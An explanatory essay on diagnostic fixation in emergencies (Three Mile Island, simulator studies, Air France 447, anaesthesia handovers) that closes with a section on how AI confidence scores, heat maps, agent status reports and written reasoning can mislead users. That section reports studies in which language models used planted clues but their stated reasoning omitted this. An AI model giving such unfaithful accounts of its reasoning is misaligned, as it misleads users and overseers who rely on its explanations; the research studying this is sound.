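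In the pattern called "everything but that", people consider many explanations but never the right one. They jump from one action to another, so their behaviour looks incoherent to an observer. The crew at Three Mile Island turned on the containment building's fans, stopped the sump pumps and later shut down the four circulation pumps, each in response to a different effect of the same leak. In one of his two accounts of the decision, Edward Frederick said that he and his colleagues finally closed the block valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

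In "this and nothing else", people stick to one goal or strategy even though it isn't working. The crew kept the injection low and drained water to stop the system from going solid, and they held to this even after the block valve was closed and the leak had stopped. They didn't turn the injection pumps up again for almost an hour, and then left them on for only 18 minutes.

In "everything is O.K.", people fail to react to a change, or explain the signs away, as the crew did with the temperature of the drain pipe. This pattern fits the case less closely than the others do, because the crew thought only that the relief valve was working properly, not that the whole plant was.

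One crew showed all three patterns within a few hours, so the patterns describe how people handle a particular question rather than types of crew. The patterns explain little about causes, but Woods and colleagues suggest that people may fail to shift their attention as events unfold, recall something they know in the situation where they need it, or think of any alternative explanation.

Changing one's mind too readily is also a mistake. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner used the term "thematic vagabonding" for people who jump from one thread of a problem to the next without building a coherent picture. Woods and colleagues note that researchers had largely not studied how practitioners balance this risk against the risk of keeping a wrong diagnosis.

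### Garden-path problems

Some problems make fixation more likely no matter who is working on them. In a *garden-path problem*, strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer, and later, usually weaker cues point to the right one. The term comes from work by Paul Johnson and colleagues, who attribute these errors to a way of reasoning that usually works but does not suit this kind of problem.

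A made-up example shows why these problems are hard. Suppose two explanations are equally likely at first, and an early cue is 20 times more probable under the wrong one. Independent cues then arrive, each three times more probable under the right one.

| Evidence so far | Odds, wrong to right | Chance that the right explanation is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Early cue | 20 to 1 | 5% |
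| One later cue | 20 to 3 | 13% |
| Two later cues | 20 to 9 | 31% |
| Three later cues | 20 to 27 | 57% |

Even a perfect reasoner would keep the wrong diagnosis until the third of the later cues appears, because the evidence supports it up to that point.

Crews keep a wrong diagnosis because they judge each later cue by itself. No single later cue is strong enough to overturn the early one, so they never change their minds. They can easily overlook that when they explain cues away, their diagnosis depends on every excuse being true. If three unrelated excuses each have a one in three chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in 27.

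At Three Mile Island, the early cue was the rising water level in the pressurizer. Each later cue had a harmless explanation or seemed to be a separate problem.

### A hundred alarms

The crew also had to find the later cues amid other signals, including about 100 alarms that went off in the control room within minutes. Craig Faust told the President's Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." He said it gave them no useful information.

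Faust complained that the alarms were unhelpful, not that they were false. Any sudden shutdown sets off many alarms, with or without a leak, so they were not evidence of one. Checking 100 alarms at one minute each would also take one person an hour and 40 minutes, and by that point in the accident the cooling system had lost over a third of its water.

An airliner crew had a similar experience in 1991, in an incident that Woods and colleagues take from an unpublished report. As the aircraft climbed through 24,000 feet at night, warnings began to appear about an overheated engine, a leaking air duct, low oil pressure, the flaps and other systems. The four pilots turned back. They sorted through 54 messages and worked on more than 20 checklists. The wing and the mounting of one engine were on fire, but no cockpit display indicated a fire, and the pilots learned of it from air traffic control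 after touching down.

### When discounting a reading is correct

Operators learn to disregard some alarms for good reason. If an alarm sounds 50 times a year and only one is a real fault, an operator who always assumes it is false will be right 98 percent of the time. In an emergency, chasing every odd reading would also take attention away from the ones that matter. Woods and colleagues therefore regard discounting readings as part of good diagnosis, but also as a dilemma, because the operator has to decide which ones to discount before knowing which are red herrings.

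Even if an alarm is false 49 times out of 50, an easy and harmless check can be worth making. The decision is harder when acting on a false alarm could itself do harm. A 1994 simulator experiment happened to include such a case. Seven crews saw the pressure and water level in their reactor's cooling system drop so far that they considered starting the emergency injection by hand, which might have cut off the water supply they had just restored to the steam generators. All seven decided that their own actions had cooled the water and made it contract, so they held off. Six crews were right, but the seventh crew's reactor had a leaking relief valve.

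The readings looked much the same with and without the leak. The seventh crew reasoned in much the same way as the other six, though anyone who watched only that crew would probably say they had ignored the warning signs.

### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) ran the experiment and reported it to the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. Reactor crews by then had detailed emergency procedures, and some people thought they only needed to follow them. To test this, the researchers filmed up to 11 crews from each of two plants on the plants' own training simulators. Most crews had four or five members. Some crews were working shifts together at the time, while others were licensed office staff.

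There were two basic emergencies, each in two versions:

- *A hidden leak.* Water escaped from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system into a low-pressure system outside the containment building. That system's relief valve discharged into a tank inside the building, which burst. The first signs therefore suggested an ordinary leak inside the building, as in a garden-path problem.
- *A lost heat sink.* The steam generators lost their water supply, as at Three Mile Island. While following the procedure, the crew opened the relief valve on the pressurizer and closed it again. The valve then read closed but leaked.

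| Scenario | Crews | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden leak, plant 1 | 11 | 8 traced all the signs to one leak |
| Hidden leak, plant 2 | 9 | All found a problem in the low-pressure system, some of them late |
| Lost heat sink, plant 1 | 8 | 5 identified the leak from the pressurizer |
| Lost heat sink, plant 2 | 10 | 3 shut the block valve as a matter of course, 5 suspected a leak and shut it, 2 suspected nothing |

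Crews had to reason beyond the written procedures in all four scenarios. At plant 2, only one of the nine crews could reach the instructions for the hidden leak by following the steps. For the other eight, the sign that would have sent them there appeared too late, or the steps took them elsewhere. In the lost heat sink scenarios, the procedures didn't help crews deal with a leaking relief valve. Roth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be difficult in this way, so the results don't show how often real emergencies require crews to reason beyond the procedures.

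Roth and colleagues put the share of crews in difficulty at about 10 percent, which amounts to counting one crew per scenario. Their detailed results show a higher share in the two heat sink scenarios, where three of eight crews missed the leak in the first and two of seven missed it in the second. Roth and colleagues add that the procedures would eventually have led even these crews to protect the core.

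### What the better crews did

The better crews tried to explain anything they didn't expect, and looked for an explanation that covered all the signs. In the first heat sink scenario, the pressure and the water level in the pressurizer both fell at first, which the crews' own cooling of the reactor could explain. Then the level rose while the pressure kept falling, as at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse.

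Two crews saw the same signs but responded very differently. In one crew, an operator announced that the level was shooting up, and within a minute the crew was discussing a steam leak from the pressurizer. They had closed the block valve about five minutes after the announcement. The other crew noticed the rising level, the steam in the reactor and the bursting tank, and considered a leaking pump seal, but never connected the signs. Nearly 16 minutes after he noticed the level, the supervising operator said, "There's something we can't account for over here." He decided to concentrate on restoring the water supply.

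In the second hidden leak scenario, five of the nine crews realized early that they didn't have an ordinary leak inside the containment building, because humidity and radiation there were too low for the rate at which the reactor was losing water. They could tell only because they had worked out what an ordinary leak should look like.

Noticing one alarm could make a large difference. In the first hidden leak scenario, an alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system sounded shortly before the reactor shut down and many other alarms went off. Six of the 11 crews didn't know about it afterwards, including one in which somebody had read it out. All five crews that knew about it then checked that system's gauges. Of the six that didn't know, four found the problem only after a phone call from an instructor playing a worker in another building, one worked it out from the burst tank and a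 printout of past alarms, and one never found it.

Sharing information mattered too. One shift supervisor saw that the tank had burst and didn't tell the operator directing the response. Five crews in the first hidden leak scenario began with an implausible explanation, and three later replaced it with a better one. Each time, the new explanation came from a different person than the old one. This fits other evidence that a fresh viewpoint usually breaks a fixation.

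A preference for a single cause did not always help. It was correct in the first hidden leak scenario, where two crews wrongly concluded they had two separate leaks. But the lost heat sink scenarios had two faults, and a crew that attributed every symptom to its own cooling would miss the second.

Roth also rated the crews' teamwork on seven-point scales. Four crews, one in each scenario, had clearly done worse at the technical task.

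| Average rating | 33 better cases | 4 weaker cases |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Openness to suggestions | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Coordination | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Adaptability | 5.2 | 3.0 |

All the differences except the one in openness were statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that teamwork improves diagnosis. Roth was the only rater, and she had already transcribed the tapes, so she knew how each crew had done. The largest difference, in adaptability, is also partly circular, because she tended to give high ratings to crews that detected and pursued the main signs of the fault.

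### The hindsight objection

Her ratings raise a problem for the whole idea of fixation, because people who know how events ended judge those involved differently. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned the outcome of a historical episode rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they had learned. Warning people about the effect doesn't remove it, but asking them to explain how other outcomes could have happened seems to work better.

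Experts do something similar when they judge decisions. Woods and colleagues describe a study in which anaesthesiologists reviewed cases that were identical except for the outcome. They consistently rated the care substandard when the patient had fared badly and acceptable otherwise.

Judgements of fixation are vulnerable to hindsight because the second criterion requires that the crew had an opportunity to revise its diagnosis. To show this, an investigator has to identify the cue that should have alerted the crew, which is easy once the investigator knows about the stuck valve. Woods and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Accident reports also don't cover crews that dismissed a strange reading and were right, so persistence that would otherwise pass for steady judgement is called fixation when the crew turns out to be wrong.

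"Loss of situation awareness", which loosely means losing track of what a system is doing and where it is heading, has a worse problem. If the only evidence for the loss is that the crew was wrong about the system, calling it a loss of situation awareness only restates the error. Woods and colleagues use the phrase only to refer to processes such as directing attention and forming expectations, and they note that researchers disagree about whether situation awareness is a process or its result.

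The simulator study answers part of the objection. Roth and colleagues chose each fault before the crews began, and gave several crews nearly the same evidence. In the first heat sink scenario, five of the eight trained crews found the leaking relief valve. If the leak had been as obvious as it looks in hindsight, all eight would have found it, and if the evidence had been too poor, probably none would have. The tapes also recorded what people said at the time, before anyone could reshape their memories to fit the outcome.

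The study can't show what the crews were thinking. Roth and colleagues assumed that a crew hadn't noticed a sign if nobody mentioned it, so they may have counted some signs as missed that a crew had noticed but not mentioned. It is also unclear whether the crew who turned back to the water supply were fixated. They knew that something else was wrong, checked that the core was still being cooled and chose the problem they thought was more urgent.

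A better explanation would identify which step of the reasoning failed and predict when it will fail again. Woods, Pople and Roth (1990) sought one in *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, using a computer program that monitors a simulated reactor, detects unexpected behaviour and generates hypotheses about it. They could change the knowledge built into the program, or make the accident more complicated, and see how the diagnosis changed. They judged the changes plausible, which is encouraging but not a demanding test.

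Roth and colleagues describe comparing this program with a crew of two training instructors on each version of the hidden leak. Both followed the same line of reasoning, but the program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly. The instructors did most of their diagnosing when the written procedures left them time.

In the main study, the hidden leak required crews to diagnose and follow procedures at the same time. Some crews split up, so that one group looked for the leak while the other continued the procedures. These crews reached the procedure for cooling down the reactor after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that switched back and forth between the two jobs. But the crews chose how to organize themselves, so the ones that split up may simply have been better.

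## What a person who arrives late can see

Brian Mehler, a supervisor from the next shift, walked into the Three Mile Island control room after the accident had begun, having taken no part in the crew's decisions. He looked at the panel, called up some temperatures and told the foreman to close the block valve. The leak stopped about half an hour after he arrived. His success fits a common belief about fixation, that a *fresh arrival*, someone who joins a crew after it has formed its picture of the problem, can see what the crew missed, although other people had joined this crew before him and none of them had closed the valve.

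### Mehler's half hour

An engineer phoned Mehler at home at about 5 a.m. and told him the turbine and the reactor had tripped. He reached the control room at about 5:50, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island's *Deposition of Metropolitan Edison Company by Brian A. Mehler* (1979). He was due to work in Unit 1 that day. Ken Bryan, the supervisor on duty there, had come over to help in Unit 2, and when Bryan went back, Mehler stayed, though nobody gave him a particular job.

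Mehler looked over the shoulder of Fred Scheimann, the shift foreman, at the pressurizer's instruments. The pressure was roughly 900 pounds per square inch, less than half its normal value, but the pressurizer was full. Mehler concluded that steam had collected in the hot legs, the pipes that carry water from the reactor to the steam generators. He thought the low pressure meant that either the pressurizer's heaters weren't working or the system had a leak.

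Suspecting the heaters was reasonable, because their circuit breakers stood in a hot area and often tripped. Mehler sent Carl Guthrie, a foreman who had just arrived, to check them. Mehler then requested the temperatures of three drain pipes from the computer, one below the relief valve and one below each of the two safety valves. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979), recorded that May, he said the safety valves' pipes were within a couple of degrees of each other and the relief valve's was roughly 26 degrees hotter. In July he put the difference at 16 to 20 degrees.

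Mehler told Scheimann to close the block valve. The pressure was already recovering when Guthrie came back and reported that all the heater breakers were closed, so Mehler had acted before he could rule out his other explanation.

Mehler's way of reading the temperatures was better than the one in the plant's procedures. The procedures compared a single pipe with a fixed number, which was little help because the pipe had been hot for weeks. He compared the pipe with its two neighbours, so any heat that affected all three equally cancelled out. He also knew how the three normally compared. As he remembered it, one or the other of the safety valves had been running a few degrees hot for about a month, but the relief valve never had.

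Better training doesn't explain his success. He told the President's Commission that he had never been trained specifically to recognize a relief valve that had stuck open, or taught to suspect the valve whenever it opened. He had not heard of the incident at Davis-Besse. His instructors had drilled him in the rule against going solid, as they had everyone else. He had even noticed that the panel showed the relief valve as closed.

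He had one small advantage because he had heard that another shift once got steam in the hot legs. He believed it happened while they were heating up the reactor, though he never learned the details. Hearing about it made a full pressurizer at low pressure less strange to him than to people who had never heard of such a thing.

### What Mehler got wrong

The relief valve had been draining the system for over two hours, but Mehler thought it was only "weeping", or partly open. The temperature difference was small, and he reasoned that a fully open valve would have made the pressure fall sharply.

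Mehler's reasoning would have been sound if the loop had been full of liquid. Once the water is boiling, new steam replaces much of the steam that escapes, so the pressure falls more slowly. The pressure gauge was correct, but he took the slow fall as a sign of a small leak, much as the crew had taken the high water level as a sign of a full system.

He therefore did not realize how much water the reactor had lost. He hadn't checked how much water the injection pumps were adding or how much the crew was draining out, and he didn't learn until later in the day that the disc on the discharge tank had burst. With the heaters working and the pressure rising, he thought the remaining job was to let the steam out of the hot legs.

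That meant opening valves by hand inside the containment building. Mehler asked a colleague to prepare a radiation work permit so the two of them could go in. At about 6:45 the radiation alarms sounded, and entry became impossible. Mehler told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that nobody in his discussions at that stage had considered turning up the injection pumps to fill the system. The crew did not turn them up until almost an hour after the block valve closed.

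### Who deserves the credit

Accounts differ on how the block valve came to be closed. Shortly after 6 a.m., Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the plant, joined a conference call with George Kunder and two senior managers from the utility. Rogers testified that he asked whether the valve was shut. Kunder didn't know and sent someone to find out, and Rogers was told that it was shut.

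Edward Frederick, the control room operator, gave two accounts of how the valve came to be closed. In one, a supervisor coming on for the next shift suggested closing it. In the other, Frederick and his colleagues closed it because they had run out of ideas.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Frederick's first version describes Mehler, or someone in exactly his position. Frederick's second version may be how the decision looked to an operator who hadn't followed Mehler's reasoning. Rogers was told that the valve was shut, but this is poor evidence that his question prompted anyone to close it, since the answer would also have been correct if Mehler had ordered it closed a few minutes before.

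Mehler's account is the most detailed, and its main points stayed the same from May to July. He said that nobody had suggested the idea to him, he didn't know about Rogers's call, and he hadn't known Kunder was there. The inspector who interviewed him in May recalled a computer printout of the temperatures from about 6:18, four minutes before the valve closed, which suggests that somebody looked at them just before the decision.

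Mehler's memory for times was poor. In May he thought he had called up the temperatures at around 5:55, and in July he was sure he had ordered the valve closed at 6:10. If the 6:18 printout was his, he spent nearly half an hour working out what was going on, so the answer was not immediately obvious to him. The Commission did not settle who was responsible for closing the valve. Mehler seems the most likely, but Rogers may have thought of the same valve at almost the same time, while on the telephone.

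### The people who came before him

George Kunder had walked into the same control room an hour earlier. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Taped Interview No. 12* (1979), he says that the pressurizer was full or nearly full, that the pressure had been low enough to start the injection pumps, and that someone told him the disc on the discharge tank had burst. He suspected that the pumps had overfilled the system, so he asked how long they had run.

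Bryan told Kunder that the relief valve's pipe was at about 230°F and cooling. Years before, Kunder had seen a disc burst in Unit 1 after what he remembered as a similar shutdown. If the relief valve had stayed open a little too long and then closed, that would explain the hot pipe, the burst disc and the slight rise in pressure in the containment building. He did not look into the temperature any further.

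| | Kunder | Mehler |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | About 4:50 | About 5:50 |
| Familiarity with the panel | Little | Licensed to supervise operations in both units |
| What he learned about the drain pipes | One temperature, with the news that it was falling | The temperatures of all three pipes |
| Relevant past event | A burst disc with a harmless cause | Steam in the hot legs on another shift |
| First explanation | The pumps had overfilled the system | The heaters were off or there was a leak |
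| What he did | Asked for more people | Had the block valve closed |

Kunder was new to the situation, but much of his information came from people who already had an explanation for it. "About 230 and cooling" included both a temperature and the interpretation that the valve had closed. Mehler also heard the crew's views, and he accepted their word that a tube had ruptured in one of the steam generators. But he got the readings on the relief valve himself and learned only afterwards how the crew had interpreted them.

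Mehler also had the advantage of arriving later. When Kunder arrived, the relief valve's pipe had supposedly been cooling for 50 minutes. By 6:18 it had supposedly been cooling for more than two hours, so leftover heat was a much weaker explanation for why it was still hot. A member of the original crew who looked at the pipe again at 6:18 with an open mind would have had the same advantage.

Kunder's most useful decision may have been to ask for help. He thinks he told an engineer to call in the supervisor and foreman for the next shift, because the crew needed more operating experience. The time of Mehler's phone call fits this account, though Mehler said it was normal to call in a second supervisor after any trip.

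Bryan had also come in from outside, and he knew the pipe's temperature. Michael Ross, who supervised operations in Unit 1, was there by the time Mehler arrived. At least three experienced people had therefore joined the crew without correcting its misunderstanding about the relief valve.

### A test that did not need the right diagnosis

Mehler could decide to close the block valve without being sure that the relief valve was open. He told the President's Commission that the pressure was falling and there was "no harm in closing the block valve". Someone could open it again if he was wrong.

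The crew had already called up the temperatures, but Bill Zewe, the shift supervisor, told Mehler afterwards that they could not tell from the readings that the valve was open. Mehler said he would have found this strange at first, but later thought he understood it. The three pipes join a common line, so steam from the relief valve could have heated all three and hidden the difference, though he called this a guess.

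The crew also considered the test riskier than Mehler did. According to one of the interviewers in *Taped Interview No. 12*, Zewe's crew had been reluctant to close the block valve unless they were sure they had to, because they were afraid it would stick shut. One of the other operators at the interview said he would probably have hesitated too, and another said both units had had bad luck with such valves failing to open or close. Mehler could not remember a block valve ever sticking.

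A simple rule shows how much this fear should have mattered. Closing the valve is worth the risk if:

chance of a leak × harm from leaving it open > chance of sticking × harm from sticking

Suppose the block valve sticks shut once in 20 closures, and that a block valve stuck shut does a tenth as much harm as leaving a stuck relief valve open. The crew should then close the block valve if the chance of a leak is more than 0.5 percent (1/20 × 1/10).

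In the earlier example of the relief valve's light, an operator who understood the light put the chance that the valve was open at 2 percent from the start, and so should close the block valve immediately. An operator who mistook the light for a position sensor reached only 0.2 percent, even after further evidence, and would leave the block valve alone. With these made-up numbers, a moderate fear that the block valve will stick is enough to stop the test only if the operator has misunderstood the light.

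The fear proved unfounded that day, though the crew could not have known this at 5 a.m. Operators later opened and closed the block valve repeatedly to control the pressure, as the inspector recounted during Mehler's interview with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Mehler succeeded in stopping the leak but not in restoring the injection, partly because the first step required less understanding of the system's condition. Closing the block valve was a test that would stop the leak whether the relief valve was slightly or fully open. To restore the injection, somebody had to overrule the fear of going solid, which required understanding that a full pressurizer could sit above a half-empty system. Mehler knew there was steam in the hot legs, but he had no better idea than the crew of how much water was missing.

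### What the research on fresh viewpoints found

Woods and colleagues report a 1987 finding that it usually takes a person with a fresh point of view to break an individual or a team out of a fixation. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) summarizes an earlier study by David Woods that gives an idea of the evidence. In 99 simulated emergencies at nuclear plants, 23 experienced crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions, but only outsiders caught the operators' misjudgements of the state of the plant.

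This finding is good evidence that people struggle to correct their own diagnoses, but it does not show that a newcomer will usually correct them, because it covers only fixations that somebody broke. A manager deciding whether to send in another supervisor needs to know how often newcomers succeed, which can be very different from the share of broken fixations that newcomers broke.

Suppose 100 crews have the wrong diagnosis and a newcomer joins each one. The newcomer corrects the diagnosis in 20 cases, the crew corrects it unaided in 5, and nobody corrects it in time in the other 75.

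| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of corrections came from newcomers? | 20 ÷ 25 | 80% |
| How often did a newcomer correct the crew? | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |

Both answers describe the same 100 crews. "It usually takes a newcomer" is true of them, and so is "newcomers usually fail".

The definition of fixation also biases the comparison in favour of newcomers. A wrong judgement counts as a fixation only if it persists, so a crew that corrects itself within a minute is not counted. People also remember rescues more easily than failures. Accounts of Three Mile Island include Mehler's arrival because the valve was closed soon afterwards, but they barely mention Bryan and Ross as people who might have closed it.

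In simulator studies, the outsider may already know which fault the researchers planted. Finding it would then show that the crew had missed something, but not that a newcomer who knew no more than the crew would have found it.

A fresh viewpoint can also come from someone already in the crew, as it sometimes did in the simulated emergencies that Roth and colleagues filmed. Woods and colleagues say a viewpoint is useful when the immediate context has not biased it. They mention adding someone with a different background, having some team members form their views separately, or giving one person or group the job of criticizing the others' assessment.

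Kunder's case suggests that if a newcomer's information all comes from the crew, the newcomer's agreement adds little to what the crew already believed. The newcomer needs some readings that the crew has not already explained. But a newcomer who gets no briefing may waste time or undo something important. Mehler needed to know that the circulation pumps were off and that the crew had isolated one of the steam generators, and Zewe could tell him faster than he could work it out.

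### The captain of Air France 447

The captain of Air France 447 came to the emergency fresh and had more experience than either of the pilots at the controls. He had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and he returned about a minute and a half after it did. By then the aeroplane had stalled and was falling. The copilots told him that they had lost control, did not understand why and had tried everything.

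The captain had less than three minutes before the aeroplane hit the sea. According to French investigators at the BEA, he never identified the stall aloud. Less than a minute before the crash, the copilot at the controls said he had been holding the nose up for some time, and the captain told him not to climb. By then the aeroplane was too low to recover.

The instruments showed the nose above the horizon while the altitude was falling very fast, a combination that a stall explains well. But the captain had missed the climb and loss of speed that led to the stall, and seeing them would have made it much easier to recognize. The stall warning soon stopped, and the copilots' summary gave him no usable account of what had happened before he arrived. They did not tell him the most important fact, the nose-up input, until it was too late.

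Missing earlier events therefore helped Mehler, who had not watched the relief valve's light go off just when everyone expected the valve to close, but it hurt the captain, who had not watched the aeroplane climb.

At Three Mile Island, shutting the block valve soon raised the pressure, which gave the crew a reason to leave it shut. The captain of Air France 447 had no corrective action that would show such a quick sign of success. Lowering the nose was the right action, but the aircraft would lose height at first and the stall warning could come back.

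This failure suggests that people who arrive late need time, a few trustworthy readings and some account of what has already happened. It is only one case, in extreme conditions, so it doesn't show that they are useless.

### Relief anaesthetists and handovers

Accidents are too rare to show how often newcomers help. Hospitals offer far more cases, because one anaesthetist often relieves another in the middle of an operation.

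In 1982 Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues published an analysis of just over 1,000 preventable incidents that anaesthetists had described to them. The relief anaesthetist discovered an error or its cause in 28 incidents, while the relief itself caused or contributed to the problem in 10. On these counts alone, relief appeared to help nearly three times as often as it harmed.

The ratio probably makes relief look better than it is, since both numbers depend on what people notice and remember. An anaesthetist who takes over and finds an empty drug bag has a clear incident to report. One who never hears about a patient's allergy may not connect a later reaction with the handover. The study also didn't count the times when someone took over, failed to notice an error and left the patient no better or worse off.

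Leif Saager and colleagues (2014) studied about 139,000 operations at the Cleveland Clinic and found that each additional handover was associated with about 8 percent higher odds of death or serious complications. Philip Jones and colleagues (2018) studied about 313,000 patients who had major surgery in Ontario. Among those whose anaesthetist handed over completely to another, 44 percent died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29 percent of the others.

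Much of that gap comes from the kinds of operations involved. Long or difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift and to go badly. When Jones and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to about 7. Unmeasured differences might account for some or all of the rest. Maxim Terekhov and colleagues (2016) found no link between handovers and bad outcomes at a different American hospital.

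A randomized trial avoids this problem, because chance decides which patients get a handover. Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022) ran one in 12 German hospitals with about 1,800 patients who were already seriously ill and having fairly long operations. Of the patients with a handover, 30 percent died, were readmitted or had serious complications, compared with 33 percent of those without. The difference could easily be due to chance, as the results were compatible with anything from about 7 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to about 2 points more. A harm as large as the one in Ontario therefore looks unlikely for patients like these.

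The trial is the best evidence on whether handovers harm patients on average, and it found no sign that they do. It is much weaker evidence about fixation, because in most operations the first anaesthetist has made no serious error for the second to find. Even if newcomers were excellent at spotting errors, the average might not show it, because few patients would benefit and information lost in the handover could offset the gain.

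A handover also replaces one person with another, whereas Mehler joined a crew that stayed. The crew could still tell him what had happened, and he could look at the panel while they ran the plant. The closest match in the hospital studies is a short break, when a colleague takes over for a few minutes until the first anaesthetist returns. Terekhov and colleagues found slightly better outcomes in operations with such breaks. Their study was not a trial, and the first anaesthetist's rest could explain the result as well as the colleague's fresh look could.

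## What an AI aid's score, explanation or status report measures

AI decision aids read X-rays and help sort alarms, and AI agents carry out whole tasks and report when they finish. Users rarely see how these systems reach a result. They see a confidence score, a highlighted image, a written explanation or the word "done", any of which can mislead them as the relief valve's light misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

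| Output | Where it comes from | What a user may take it to mean | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80% confident" | A calculation that engineers have matched to results in past cases | This answer has an 80 percent chance of being right | Instrument outside its valid range |
| Heat map | Changes in the score when parts of the input change | The aid had a good reason | Proxy |
| Written reasoning | The same model that writes the answer | These steps produced the answer | Proxy |
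| "Done" or "tests passed" | A step the agent took or a check it ran | The task is finished and the result works | Command indication or proxy |

### Confidence scores

A program that looks for tumours in scans gives each image a score between 0 and 1. The score is not necessarily the probability of a tumour, so engineers compare it with what happened in past cases. The score is *calibrated* if 80 percent of the patients with a score of 0.8 had a tumour, and the other scores match in the same way.

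Calibration is measured across a group of patients, so a calibrated score can still be far off for some of them. Suppose the program gives 1,000 patients a score of 80 percent, and 100 of them have old lung scars that it often mistakes for tumours.

| Patients who score 80% | Number | Number with a tumour | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without scars | 900 | 756 | 84% |
| With scars | 100 | 44 | 44% |
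| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The score is exactly right for the whole group, but a patient with scars is more likely than not to be healthy. The hospital could discover this by checking patients with scars separately, if someone thought to do so and there were enough cases. Even with 100 such patients, the estimate of 44 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Moving the program to another clinic can also make the score wrong. Suppose the engineers calibrated it where 20 percent of patients had tumours, which is odds of 1 to 4. A score of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so the scan must have multiplied the odds by 16. At a screening clinic where only 2 percent of patients have tumours, the same scan gives:

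odds = 1/49 × 16 = 16/49, or a chance of about 25 percent

The screen would still show 80 percent. A pulse oximeter has a similar limit, because its calibration curve holds only for blood like that of the volunteers it was tested on. Engineers can correct the score if they know how common tumours are locally and if tumours look the same in both places.

The level transmitter at Texas City covered 4 to 9 feet, and that range could have been printed on a label. The range of a program that scores images can't be written down in the same way, because an image has thousands of pixels and nobody can list the combinations for which the score is valid. A program that can only choose between "tumour" and "no tumour" will also give a score to an image outside its range, such as a photograph of a cat.

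### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected the score most. A simple way to make one is to cover a small patch of the image, run the program again, record how far the score falls, and repeat this for every patch.

Suppose a program gives an X-ray a 90 percent chance of showing a collapsed lung. Covering one patch of the chest lowers the score to 40 percent, and covering any other patch makes little difference. A map of these effects correctly highlights that patch, and a radiologist sees the edge of the collapsed lung there.

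The same patch may contain a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. If most of the collapsed lungs in the training images had drains, the program may have learned to recognize the tube. It would do well on patients who already had drains but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The map would look the same whether the program was using the lung or the tube, so it gives no evidence about which one the program used (a likelihood ratio of 1). Someone could find out by erasing only the tube and running the program again.

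A heat map can also leave out something important. If the program gives 90 percent whenever it detects *either* the lung's edge or the tube, and the two are in different patches, covering only one of them leaves the score at 90 percent. The map then highlights neither, although the score depends on both.

The highlighted location is therefore a weaker proxy for a sound reason than the pressurizer's water level was for the amount of water in the reactor. Physics explains why the level normally follows the amount of water and when it stops doing so, but no similar law connects highlighting the right place with having a sound reason.

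### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as the answer, and the text can leave out something that changed the answer, even though it reads like a colleague's explanation.

Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4 describes a test of whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a clue that points to one of the answers. They keep only the cases in which the clue made the model switch to that answer, and count how often its reasoning mentions using the clue.

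According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using the clues 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Claude Opus 4 used the clues much less often, but when it did, it reported this about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic called its models "still far from perfectly faithful".

Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of clue. The rate at which the models reported using a clue ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. It varied with the kind of clue, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. When the clue was an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier, the rate was only 35.5 percent.

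These rates can be used to calculate how strongly the absence of a clue from a model's reasoning suggests that the model did not use it. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a clue in the question determined the answer, then reads the reasoning and finds no mention of the clue. Suppose also that the model never says it used a clue when it did not.

| Model | Admits using a clue | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that the clue determined the answer |
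|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 0.60 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 0.10 | 9% |

When DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's reasoning did not mention the clue, that was quite good evidence that the model had not used it, provided the user could read the reasoning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same omission was only slightly better evidence than the unlit light at Three Mile Island was of a closed valve.

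Many users read only the final answer. Using a keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the clue in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases from the same 12 models and finds that they diverged in 55.4 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most open reasoning in Young's test, they diverged in 92.5 percent.

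The AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran the broadest version of the test, reported in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*. It covers thirty models, including the 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written that the test no longer worked because its newer models had stopped using the clues. Redwood Research found that those models still used the clues, though less often when the clue was wrong. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong clues fairly often, and their explanations rarely mentioned this.

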